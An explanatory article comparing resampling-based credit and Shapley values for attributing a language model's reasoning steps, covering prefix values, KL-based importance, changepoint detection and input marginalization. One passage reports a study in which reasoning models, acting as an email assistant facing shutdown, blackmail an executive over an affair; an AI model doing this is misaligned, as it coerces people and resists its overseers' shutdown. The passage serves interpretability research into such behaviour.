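# Resampling attribution versus Shapley values for explaining sequence models

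## The two ways of giving credit to a step

Attribution, in machine learning, means dividing credit for an outcome among the things that produced it. When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, those things are the parts of its reasoning. If a model solves a geometry problem in three hundred short paragraphs, for example, attribution assigns each paragraph a share of the credit for the right answer. Researchers have two main ways to do this. Resampling attribution has the model write again from a chosen point and compares the results with and without a given paragraph. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a paragraph's contribution over every order in which the paragraphs could be added, starting from none. The two methods measure different quantities, so they can give different numbers for the same text even with unlimited computing power.

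### How a model writes a trace

A trace is the sequence a model wrote for one prompt, such as a chain of reasoning ending in an answer. A step is the unit that receives credit, and it can be as small as a token (a word or a piece of one) or as large as a block of instructions. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because each new token depends on the text before it, changing an early sentence can change everything after it.

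Because of the random draws, one starting text can lead to many endings. A rollout is one completion sampled from a given point. The prefix value at that point is the expected outcome when the model continues from there, and researchers estimate it by averaging over a batch of rollouts. Write x for the prompt, a₁, …, aₙ for the steps of the trace, and Vₜ for the prefix value after step t:

Vₜ = E[outcome | x, a₁, …, aₜ]

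If the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Vₜ is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct given what it has written so far, and V₀ is that probability given only the prompt.

The forward resampling credit of a step is the prefix value just after it minus the prefix value just before it:

forward resampling credit of step t = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

For Vₜ, the model rewrites everything after the step, and for Vₜ₋₁ it rewrites the step as well. This compares the step with the model's average behaviour at that point, which includes rollouts where the model writes the same step again.

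*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. At two places in its trace, the model writes in nearly the same words that it may have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual (correct) answer does not change. The second time, it finds a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%, a credit of 0.42. Du and colleagues call this credit the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. In that field, "value function" means the prefix value, but game theorists use the same phrase for the function v(S) defined below.

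A step can get zero credit even when the answer depends on it. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. The line that works out a sub-expression is logically necessary, and a different line there might have led to a wrong answer. The line still gets zero credit because the model was going to succeed anyway. Du and colleagues argue that this is not a flaw, because the step gave no new information about where the model was heading. That is reasonable for a measure of what changed the model's course, but finding out what the answer depends on requires a different measure.

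### The step and the outcome

Computing a step's credit requires first deciding what counts as a step and what counts as the outcome. Both decisions change what the credit means.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning traces into sentences because single tokens are less coherent and paragraphs are more likely to combine several pieces of reasoning. The traces averaged about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so using sentences instead of tokens cut the number of units about thirtyfold. Du and colleagues split at blank lines instead, which produced anywhere from dozens of steps to more than a thousand. Sentences can be too coarse when a user wants to trace one keyword in a response, such as a number, a year or a name, so *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues) uses tokens.

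The choice of step size is fairly harmless for forward resampling credit. When two neighbouring steps are merged, their credits add exactly, because the prefix value between them cancels. Merging can hide detail (a gain of 0.4 followed by a loss of 0.4 becomes zero), but the other steps' credits stay the same. The Shapley value lacks this property, as an example below shows.

The choice of outcome matters more. Du and colleagues use two versions, which are whether a rollout ends in the correct answer and whether it ends in the answer the model originally gave. The two are the same when the original trace ends correctly. When it ends incorrectly, a slip that lowers the chance of the correct answer gets negative credit under the first version, but usually gets positive credit under the second because it raises the chance of the wrong answer the model gave. The first version is better for finding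 which steps helped, and the second for explaining why the model reached its answer.

A third possible outcome is the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text. Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, took the numbers in a worked arithmetic solution and measured how much the log-probability of each later number depended on the earlier ones. This requires no rollouts, because the model only has to score existing text. However, the credit applies only to that exact wording, so the same answer in other words is not counted. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes an earlier unit's effect on the sentence the model actually generated from its effect on the whole distribution of tokens the model might have put there. A large shift in that distribution may have little to do with the generated sentence.

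One can also interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a procedure that cuts the trace after each sentence, closes the reasoning, appends a phrase that elicits a final answer, and records how confident the model is. This measures what the model could already answer at that point, rather than the answer it would probably reach if it continued. Bogdan and colleagues tried both rollouts and forced answers on a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards the wrong answer, 20. At the thirteenth sentence it sets out to convert the number to decimal, which leads it to the right answer, 19. Rollouts show expected accuracy falling over the preceding sentences and then jumping at the thirteenth. Forced answers don't show this jump, presumably because the model has not yet done the conversion.

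The same thing happened across their 20 traces. Sentences that carry out calculations shifted the answers most when the model was forced to answer, but sentences that make plans or express doubt mattered more than calculations when it was free to finish its reasoning. If a chart of such results is labeled only "importance", readers can't tell which of these two effects it shows.

### Coalitions and the value function

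The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should share what they produce together. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the standard definitions. A game has a finite set N of players. Any group of players is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. In the simplest kind of game, a function v assigns each coalition S a single number v(S), its worth. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work.

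The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not yet include i is the difference that joining makes:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

How much a step contributes depends on which other steps are already present, just as a second cashier helps a shop with a queue much more than a shop with one customer.

In a trace, each step is a player. A coalition S is a set of steps we keep while removing the others, and the value function v(S) is the expected outcome of doing so. We use an expectation because the model's output is random, and *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends estimating it by running the model repeatedly on each coalition. Caching a single run per coalition is faster and makes the credits satisfy Shapley's principles exactly, but it makes the model look more consistent to users than it is.

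Chen and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game until someone defines the value function v. Unlike an employee who stays at home, a sentence removed from the input leaves a gap, and someone has to decide what the model receives in its place.

With v in hand, the fixed-context leave-one-out credit takes one line. It is the change in outcome when one removes or replaces a single step and keeps all the other text:

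leave-one-out credit of step t = v(N) − v(N \ {t})

The later steps stay fixed, even if they refer to the removed step. Bogdan and colleagues used one version of this method to measure the effect of one sentence on another. They blocked the model's attention to a sentence, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and measured how the predictions for the existing later text changed. Forward resampling would instead let the model write different later text.

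### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out credit looks at a step's marginal contribution to just one coalition, the one containing all the other steps. The Shapley value takes in all of them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the definition, which he had first published in 1953, in terms of a queue. Line the players up in random order, with every order equally likely, and let each one join in turn. A player's value is its expected marginal contribution to those ahead of it:

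φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of players, n! is the number of orders, and Pᵢ is the set of players who come before i in a given order. Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over coalitions S, each weighted by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Serrano describes a majority vote among three players, in which any coalition of two or more is worth 1 and any smaller one is worth 0. In each of the six possible orders, the player who arrives second raises the coalition's worth from 0 to 1. Each player arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Leave-one-out credit is 0 for all three, since the other two are still worth 1 together. Gao had much the same situation in mind for language models, with a model that finds a value in three places in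 its context and goes with the most common one. Gao turned to Shapley values because changing any one of the three places hardly affects the output, although the model is using all of them.

If we merge the first two players into one, as we do when we treat two neighbouring sentences as a single step, the merged player wins alone and the third never makes a difference. The Shapley values are then 1 and 0, whereas before the merger the pair had 2/3 between them and the third had 1/3. The third sentence loses all its credit only because the other two were merged. This cannot happen with forward resampling credit.

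The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the outcome with every step and the outcome with none. Linearity requires that if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, such as a score that is half for correctness and half for clarity, each step's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for the two. The null player axiom gives zero credit to a step that adds nothing to any coalition. Symmetry gives equal credit to two steps that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies Shapley values to components of chain-of-thought reasoning, calls the null player axiom "dummy". Game theorists often require only additivity, which is linearity for unweighted sums.

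Shapley proved that no other rule meets these conditions across all games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the rule is still unique when the axioms are imposed only on the family of games built from the one being analysed. This largely answers the objection that someone analysing one trace doesn't care about all games.

The theorem still takes v as given. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) collected several ways researchers had defined v for the same explanation problem, and found that the results differed so much that the uniqueness theorem was "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one of them. That is a harsh description of the theorem, which is correct, but a fair criticism of how people use it. Each value function has exactly one Shapley value, but the axioms don't determine which value function to use.

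### SHAP, and two meanings of "marginal"

Most people in machine learning know Shapley values through SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Earlier methods, such as Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, had already applied Shapley's formula to a model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley's credits have three properties they considered desirable. They also proposed defining the value function v(S) as the model's expected prediction given the values of the features in S. They noted that the order in which features are added matters when the model is nonlinear or the features depend on one another, so SHAP averages over all orders. Both conditions hold when the features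 are the sentences of an argument.

Expectations of that kind are hard to compute. As a shortcut, Lundberg and Lee suggested drawing the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. This means drawing from the marginal distribution of the missing features, so Chen and colleagues call the results "marginal Shapley values". The main alternative is to draw from a conditional distribution, which takes the known features into account. "Marginal" here describes how the missing features are filled in and doesn't refer to a marginal contribution, which is the difference in value between two coalitions and appears in every Shapley value.

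### Two choices behind every disagreement

For a given step and outcome, these credits differ only because of two separate choices: how to fill in a removed step and which coalitions to average over.

For the first choice, an analyst can delete the step, blank it out, have the model write a new one, or sample a replacement that fits the surrounding text. This choice determines the value function, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider often the most consequential decision in Shapley-based work. A toy case from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how much it can change the credit an input receives. A function takes two inputs, x and y, and returns y squared, so it ignores x. The input to explain is x = 5, y = 5, with an output of 25 against an average of about 2.5. In the data, x is 5 only when y is 5 too. Filling gaps with values that fit the known inputs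 gives x half of the 22.5 points of credit, because knowing x reveals y. Filling them with fixed reference values gives x nothing, even though the formula and the orders are the same. In a trace, a sentence that merely restates an earlier result could likewise receive credit under one method and none under the other.

The second choice is easiest to see when the filling is held constant. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares several rules for dividing an investment fund's results among the decisions behind them. Its simplest example has two features, either of which is enough to produce the full result of 1. If we treat the features as two steps that state the same necessary fact, the example works out as follows.

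| Rule | Coalitions to which the step is added | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all the other steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding steps in written order | the earlier steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | every coalition without the step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Moehle and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because adding features in a set order makes the credit depend on which one comes first. This is a strong argument when two parts of an investment strategy run side by side. It is weaker when the order is real, and the paper mentions that practitioners defend the sequential rule for this reason, because the fund decides how much to invest in each sector before it picks the stocks. A trace is an even clearer case, since the second step did not exist when the model wrote the first. A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values let a coalition form in any order,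 while order matters in a language model. One response is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some of the orders or weight them unequally.

Forward resampling credit and the Shapley value, as usually computed, differ both in the order in which steps are added and in what replaces the missing ones. Forward resampling adds steps only in written order and has the model regenerate all the later text. Gao's version of the Shapley value used every coalition of numbers and replaced the missing numbers with underscores. If the two methods disagree about a sentence, their results alone cannot show whether the orders or the underscores are responsible. Finding out requires a third calculation that changes one choice and keeps the other fixed.

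## Computing credit by resampling from the model

Forward resampling credit requires only the model that wrote the trace, software that can restart the model from any point in the text, and a way to score how each attempt ends. To compute the credit of step i:

1. Cut the trace just before step i, leaving the prompt and the first i − 1 steps.
2. Sample a batch of rollouts from there. In each one the model writes its own version of step i and of everything after it.
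3. Score the rollouts and average the scores, which gives an estimate of Vᵢ₋₁.
4. Cut the trace just after step i, so that the original step stays in place, and repeat the sampling and scoring to estimate Vᵢ.
5. Subtract the estimate of Vᵢ₋₁ from the estimate of Vᵢ.

The text that ends with step i is also the text that comes before step i + 1, so each batch between two steps is used for both, and a trace of n steps needs n + 1 batches. Because of this sharing, if one batch happens to contain too many successes, the step before it gets too much credit and the step after it gets too little, by the same amount. A small rise followed immediately by an equal fall is therefore often noise.

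### Setting up the rollouts

The rollouts have to come from the model that wrote the trace, with the same sampling settings. Du and colleagues point out that an earlier method for scoring reasoning steps had a different model finish the solutions, and a prefix that helps one model may not help another.

The outcome also has to vary, because if the model always succeeds on a problem, every credit is zero. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Such screening matters more as models improve. When Du and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the share of traces in which a correct answer was more likely than not at every step rose from 24% to 61%. In those traces the model had more or less solved the problem before it wrote anything, and no step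 turned a probable wrong answer into a right one.

Another setting, the token limit on each rollout, can create jumps unrelated to the step's content. Suppose each rollout may run for 1,024 tokens and the solution takes 3,000. Rollouts that start early in the trace hit the limit and fail. Rollouts that start later have less left to do, so the chart shows a breakthrough at the step where they begin to succeed, whatever that step contains. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found such jumps in a 3-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its trace.

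To control for this, Bulut proposes also running the model from the start of the problem for each cut, with as many tokens as the prefix and continuation have together, and checking whether continuing from the prefix does better. Across 89 problems and two small models, only one of the 178 problem-model pairs had a jump that a fresh start could not explain. However, in 127 of the pairs the model either succeeded almost at once or never did, so a mid-trace jump was a realistic possibility in only 51. The result is still a strong reason to be wary of short limits. The simplest protection is to set one limit on the total length, including the prefix, that is long enough that few rollouts reach it.

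### Thought Anchors and KL divergence

Bogdan and colleagues applied the procedure to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of their ten problems and sampled 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence. They stopped at the point in each trace where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, since later sentences could have little effect on the answer.

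They did not subtract one success rate from another. They compared the whole distribution of final answers before and after the sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

The sum runs over all final answers a. P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a when the model rewrites the sentence, and Q(a) is the share when the sentence is left unchanged. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

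They then filtered the rollouts, because the model often rewrites a sentence as the same thought in slightly different words, and we learn little from such a rollout about what would have happened without the thought. They used an embedding model to turn the original sentence and each replacement into lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. They kept only the rollouts whose replacement had a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original. They call the KL divergence computed from these rollouts "counterfactual importance."

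The base-16 problem shows why one might want a filter. The model's first answer, 20, counts a leading zero, since 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The paper prints five sentences that the model wrote in its place when resampled. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began to write out the first digit in binary. Two led to the right answer, but one of them again proposed converting the number to decimal. Without a filter, that rollout counts as one where the model reached the answer without sentence 13.

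To see which kinds of sentence matter most, Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types and averaged the counterfactual importance within each type. Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had higher averages than calculations, although calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same ten questions. Two models and ten questions are a narrow base for a claim about reasoning models in general, although the agreement between the models makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance.

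The same rollouts can show how much a sentence changes the chance that a given later sentence appears, as well as its effect on the final answer. In a trace about how often the digits 4 and 8 occur in the page numbers of a book, the model wrote that the difference it had found seemed quite large. This sentence raised by 32 percentage points the chance that the model would go through all its steps again. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made one of the later checks 22 points less likely. Measurements like these can be used to map which sentences in a trace lead to which others.

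### The signed difference

Du and colleagues object that KL divergence has no sign. Suppose one step raises the chance of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, another lowers it from 80% to 20%, and the remaining rollouts all give the same wrong answer. The KL divergence is 0.83 for both steps. It also responds to shifts between wrong answers. If a third step leaves the correct answer at 50% but moves two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the divergence is 0.42, half its value for the step that made the correct answer more likely. The signed differences in the chance of the correct answer are 0.6, −0.6 and 0 for the three steps.

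KL divergence is also never negative, so sampling noise gives a positive score even to a step that does nothing, and averaging over many steps doesn't cancel these errors. It is still a reasonable choice when there are several possible outcomes and no single one is of interest. The signed difference is better for a yes-or-no outcome or a question about one particular answer.

Du and colleagues therefore use the forward resampling credit itself and keep its sign. They collected 1,800 traces from each of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with the reasoning mode off, and a smaller set from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reasoning mode on. The problems came from six maths benchmarks, ranging from the school-level GSM8K to the AIME competition. They sampled 50 rollouts at each step and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the outcome by more than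 0.1.

When the starting chance is near a half, comparing two neighbouring batches of 50 rollouts reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at every step. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the prefix value stays flat for stretches of the trace and moves in jumps. An algorithm called PELT divides the series of values into flat stretches, with a penalty for each extra division to discourage splitting on noise. All the rollouts within a stretch then count towards one estimate, so the estimate for a stretch of 25 steps uses 1,250 rollouts. Du and colleagues keep a jump only if it exceeds 0.1 with at least 95% probability and the data are enough to locate it at a single step.

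On simulated traces with one jump at a known place, this did much better than a separate significance test at every step:

| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Flat traces with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint detection | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Separate test at each step | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |

These simulations give changepoint detection an advantage, because the simulated values really are flat between jumps. Real traces provide more convincing evidence. Du and colleagues randomly split the rollouts into two halves, identified consequential steps with one half and checked them with the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps found by changepoint detection replicated, compared with 10% to 36% of those found by separate tests. So when hundreds of steps are tested separately, the significant results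 will mostly be noise.

The method handles gradual climbs in value poorly. In simulations of a steady climb spread over five steps, it credited a single step 81% of the time. With the original answer as the outcome, signs of such climbs appeared in 4% to 13% of real series, most often in the long traces that the model wrote in reasoning mode. The method also never labels a change that reverses after one step, because a stretch must contain at least two points.

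Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with reasoning mode off and about 0.5% with it on. These figures are somewhat low because the method discards jumps that it can't assign to one step. Traces for harder problems more often contained a consequential step.

The results on sentence types agree only partly with those of Bogdan and colleagues in *Thought Anchors*. In correct traces written without reasoning mode, steps that express doubt or check earlier work were most often consequential. With reasoning mode on, calculations and doubt ranked highest. Calculations ranked that high because of GSM8K, while doubt came first on both sets of AIME problems, which are closer to the hard questions in *Thought Anchors*. The two studies also differ in models, in the size of a step, and in whether they average a score or count the steps above a threshold,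 so it is hard to attribute the disagreement about calculations to any one cause. Both studies found doubt and backtracking important despite these differences, which makes that finding safer than the one about calculations.

In incorrect traces, the step stating the final answer was most often the consequential one in both modes. With reasoning mode off, the model often seems to have made up a wrong answer at the end instead of working towards it. With reasoning mode on, the chance of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of incorrect traces, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise.

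A different experiment used 100 posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces contained a consequential step. With a hint that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, 15% did. The hint settled the answer in advance, but the model still wrote reasoning of about the same length.

For now, finding the steps that made a correct answer possible requires rollouts, though having another model read the trace and point out the important steps would take much less compute. Du and colleagues tried using a model this way, and the best one they prompted scored far below the limit set by noise in the data. Models they trained for the task did better on incorrect traces, where 55% to 60% of the steps ranked in the top 0.5% were truly consequential. For correct traces, the figure was only 8% to 16%.

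### Credit for single tokens

The same subtraction works for tokens, and researchers applied it to tokens before sentences. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled from individual tokens and used a Bayesian form of changepoint detection to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of outcomes. In the same month, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described Pivotal Token Search, which avoids sampling at every token. It measures the success rate at the two ends of a stretch of text, splits the stretch if the rates differ by more than a threshold, and repeats this on the pieces until it reaches single tokens. However, the search can miss a large gain and an equal loss within the same stretch, because they cancel out and leave the success rates at its two ends equal.

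*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 rollouts at every token for seven models and looked for tokens where the chance of success falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise. In one trace, the model has to factorise 1,092 (2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13). It writes a 7 where the 3 should be, and its chance of a correct answer drops sharply.

However, a sudden drop in the chance of success does not always coincide with a mistake. In a trace from an AIME problem, the chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the model made its arithmetic error at neither token. The model later wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself, and the chance recovered to 0.80. Credit from resampling locates the points where the chance of success changes, which can be well before or after an error.

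Ko and colleagues also drew new rollouts to check the largest credit estimates, because the largest estimates in a long trace are partly large by luck. Anyone who picks out the largest credits should do the same. For incorrect traces by Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, the model succeeded 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first token with such an estimate and 23% of the time when it restarted just after.

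### What the filter does

The filter in *Thought Anchors* changes the quantity being measured, and a short derivation shows by how much. Suppose that the model, when it rewrites step i, repeats the step's meaning with probability p. Suppose also that a repeat is worth exactly as much as the original, Vᵢ. Let U be the average prefix value after a replacement that means something else. The prefix value before the step is then an average over the two cases:

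Vᵢ₋₁ = p × Vᵢ + (1 − p) × U

Subtracting this from Vᵢ gives

Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁ = (1 − p) × (Vᵢ − U)

The left side is the forward resampling credit, which is unfiltered, and Vᵢ − U is the filtered credit. So the unfiltered credit equals the filtered credit times the probability that the model would have written something different. Du and colleagues prove this for the case where only an identical step counts as a repeat, but they did not test it on data.

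Suppose a model would write a particular step 98% of the time, and its answer is always right with the step and always wrong without it. The step's filtered credit is 1, but its forward resampling credit is 0.02, which no practical number of rollouts would distinguish from zero. Both numbers are correct. The answer depends completely on the step, but writing it only raised the model's chance of being right from 98% to 100%, because the model was already almost certain to write it.

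The filtered credit is also very hard to estimate in this case. Out of 100 rollouts, about two will contain a real replacement, and there is a 13% chance that none will. With two usable rollouts and a yes-or-no outcome, the estimate of U can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten usable rollouts, and this is one of Du and colleagues' main objections to it. At p = 0.98, getting ten usable rollouts takes about 500 attempts. It takes less compute to have the model rewrite only the step several hundred times and run full rollouts from the versions that differ.

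Du and colleagues also argue that it is hard to decide what counts as a different step, and the cut-off of 0.8 supports this. Bogdan and colleagues chose it because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different, however varied or repetitive the model was. The same rule would give a different cut-off on another set of traces.

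The assumption that repeats have the same value as the original can also fail. If the repeats have an average value R, the forward resampling credit gains a second term, p × (Vᵢ − R). When p is 0.98, a gap of 0.02 between the original and its paraphrases contributes about as much as the largest possible effect of the other 2% of replacements. Such gaps are likely in arithmetic, where two sentences that differ in one digit can have almost identical embeddings even when only one of them is correct.

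For KL divergence, under the same assumption, the unfiltered score is at most (1 − p) times the filtered one. Repetition therefore lowers the unfiltered score, which is hard to reconcile with a remark by Bogdan and colleagues that this score may overestimate the importance of sentences the model keeps repeating. The bound does lend some support to their main result. They found that the model repeats itself more often when it rewrites a calculation than when it rewrites a plan or an expression of doubt, so the filter should raise the scores of calculations the most, yet plans and expressions of doubt still scored highest.

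For single tokens the formula holds without any assumption about meaning, because a repeated token is exactly the same text, so it is a useful check on *Cliff Tokens*. Ko and colleagues call a sudden drop in the chance of success deterministic when the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. By the formula, such a token can change the chance of success by at most 0.01. Yet only measured drops of at least 0.18 counted, and between 9% and 48% of them were deterministic, depending on the model.

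The most likely explanation is noise. When the true chance of success is near a half and a token has no effect, the test still finds a drop about once in 360 tokens, and deterministic tokens, which the model predicts with near certainty, make up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the text. Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid the tokens they had found and gained less from avoiding the deterministic ones. They attribute this to the model's near-certainty about those tokens, but the gain would also be smaller if many of the drops were not real. Their finding that larger models have a greater share of deterministic drops needs rechecking for the same reason.

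The forward resampling credit is best reported with p, so that readers can tell a step that made no difference from one the model was bound to write.

### Content that comes back

Even a filtered comparison only guarantees that the thought is missing at one place. A model that skips the thought at sentence 20 can still express it at sentence 25, and the two sets of rollouts then end in much the same way, even though the thought may have been essential.

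In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by removing the thought again whenever it returns. They have the model rewrite the trace from the target sentence onwards, then search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the similarity is above a cut-off (again the median), they have the model rewrite from that sentence. They stop when no close match appears or after a maximum number of rounds. A thought's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

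Counterfactual++ importance is the KL divergence between the outcome distribution of rollouts from which the thought has disappeared and that of rollouts that keep the original sentence. It differs from counterfactual importance only in requiring the content to be absent from the whole remaining trace, not just from its original position.

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a test in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, sampled 100 rollouts per sentence, and had another model sort the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Many of the traces contain statements about survival, which readers may naturally take as the motive.

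The results go against that reading. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, sooner than any other type of sentence, and their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that form a plan scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance differed little between the types, so the extra rounds changed the conclusion.

The high score for plans comes partly from the way the method selects rollouts, because when the model never states a plan to threaten the executive, it very likely doesn't threaten him. The low score for self-preservation can't be explained this way, so it is the stronger result. But as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, it concerns only what the models wrote, and a motive could still influence a model without appearing in its text.

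*Thought Branches* also describes a method that takes less compute and estimates the effect of a kind of sentence rather than one sentence in one trace. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates and generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé. They sampled only one rollout from each sentence, grouped similar sentences across traces, and averaged the signed difference within each group. A single rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence, but the average over hundreds of similar ones can be informative. For one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a note that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

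### Replacing a step while the later text stays

All of these procedures let the model rewrite everything after the cut. Fixed-context leave-one-out credit keeps the later text, and for a long chain of reasoning it is often close to zero. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that changed or deleted one step and kept the rest. The researchers learned little from them about which steps matter, because the model could still recover the correct answer from the other steps. Later steps usually restate or build on earlier ones, so much of what a step contributed remains after it is removed.

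The fixed-context approach is older than reasoning models and comes from work on classifiers, which assign a label to a finished text. Researchers usually found out which words mattered to a classifier by blanking them out one at a time. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, showed why this can mislead. A classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. With the second comma blanked out, the probability fell to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma made the sentence more positive. The probability fell because of the blank itself, which had not appeared in ordinary sentences during training.

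Their alternative, input marginalization, averages over words that could plausibly stand in the gap. For each word in the text, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Hide the word and have BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, give a probability to every possible substitute.
2. Discard the substitutes with a probability below 0.00001.
3. Put each remaining substitute into the sentence and record the classifier's prediction.
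4. Average the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its substitute.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction. (The log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q / (1 − q).)

Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the prediction at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" cuts the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. The threshold in the second step reduces the number of substitutes per word from 30,522 to about 791, with almost no change in the results.

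On 500 movie-review sentences, words that human raters had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with blanking. In a review that called a film a bit disappointing, the method also counted "bit" against the negative label, because BERT's likely substitutes included stronger words such as "very". Blanking can't show this, since it compares the word with nothing instead of with the alternatives. Kim and colleagues adapted the idea from image classification, where researchers had already moved from blanking pixels to filling them with plausible values.

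Input marginalization and forward resampling both compare the original text with what might have stood in its place. The factor (1 − p), where p is the probability of drawing the original word, appears in both because BERT's substitutes include that word. Before the conversion to log-odds, a word that BERT would restore 98% of the time keeps only 2% of the credit it would get if the original word were excluded from the substitutes.

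The two methods base the replacement on different text. BERT sees the words on both sides of the gap, so input marginalization is a form of conditional removal, which means filling a gap with samples that fit all the kept text, including what comes later. Applied to a trace, it would give little credit to a calculation whose result the next line repeats, because the result can be inferred from that line. Forward resampling uses only the text before the step, so a later repetition can't lower the step's credit.

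The replacements also come from different places. Forward resampling takes them from the model under study, so they show what that model would have done, while input marginalization takes them from BERT, so the scores depend on how well BERT predicts the kind of text in question. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews, the score of the word "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007.

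Input marginalization can also remove several words at once. To remove two words, the method hides both, has BERT fill in the first, and then has it fill in the second given its choice for the first. This gives an expected prediction for the text with any set of words missing, which is one way to define the value function v(S) that a Shapley value requires.

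## Computing Shapley values for a sequence

A trace of n steps has 2ⁿ coalitions, which comes to about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty. Nobody can evaluate all of them for a trace of ordinary length, so analysts usually sample. The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition in terms of orders:

1. Estimate v(∅), the expected outcome with every step missing.
2. Draw a random order of the steps.
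3. Put the first step of that order back into its place in the text, leave the others out, and estimate v again.
4. Credit the step with the change in v.
5. Put back the next step in the order, credit it with the further change, and go on until the trace is complete.
6. Start again from point 2 with a new order. After many orders, average the changes recorded for each step.

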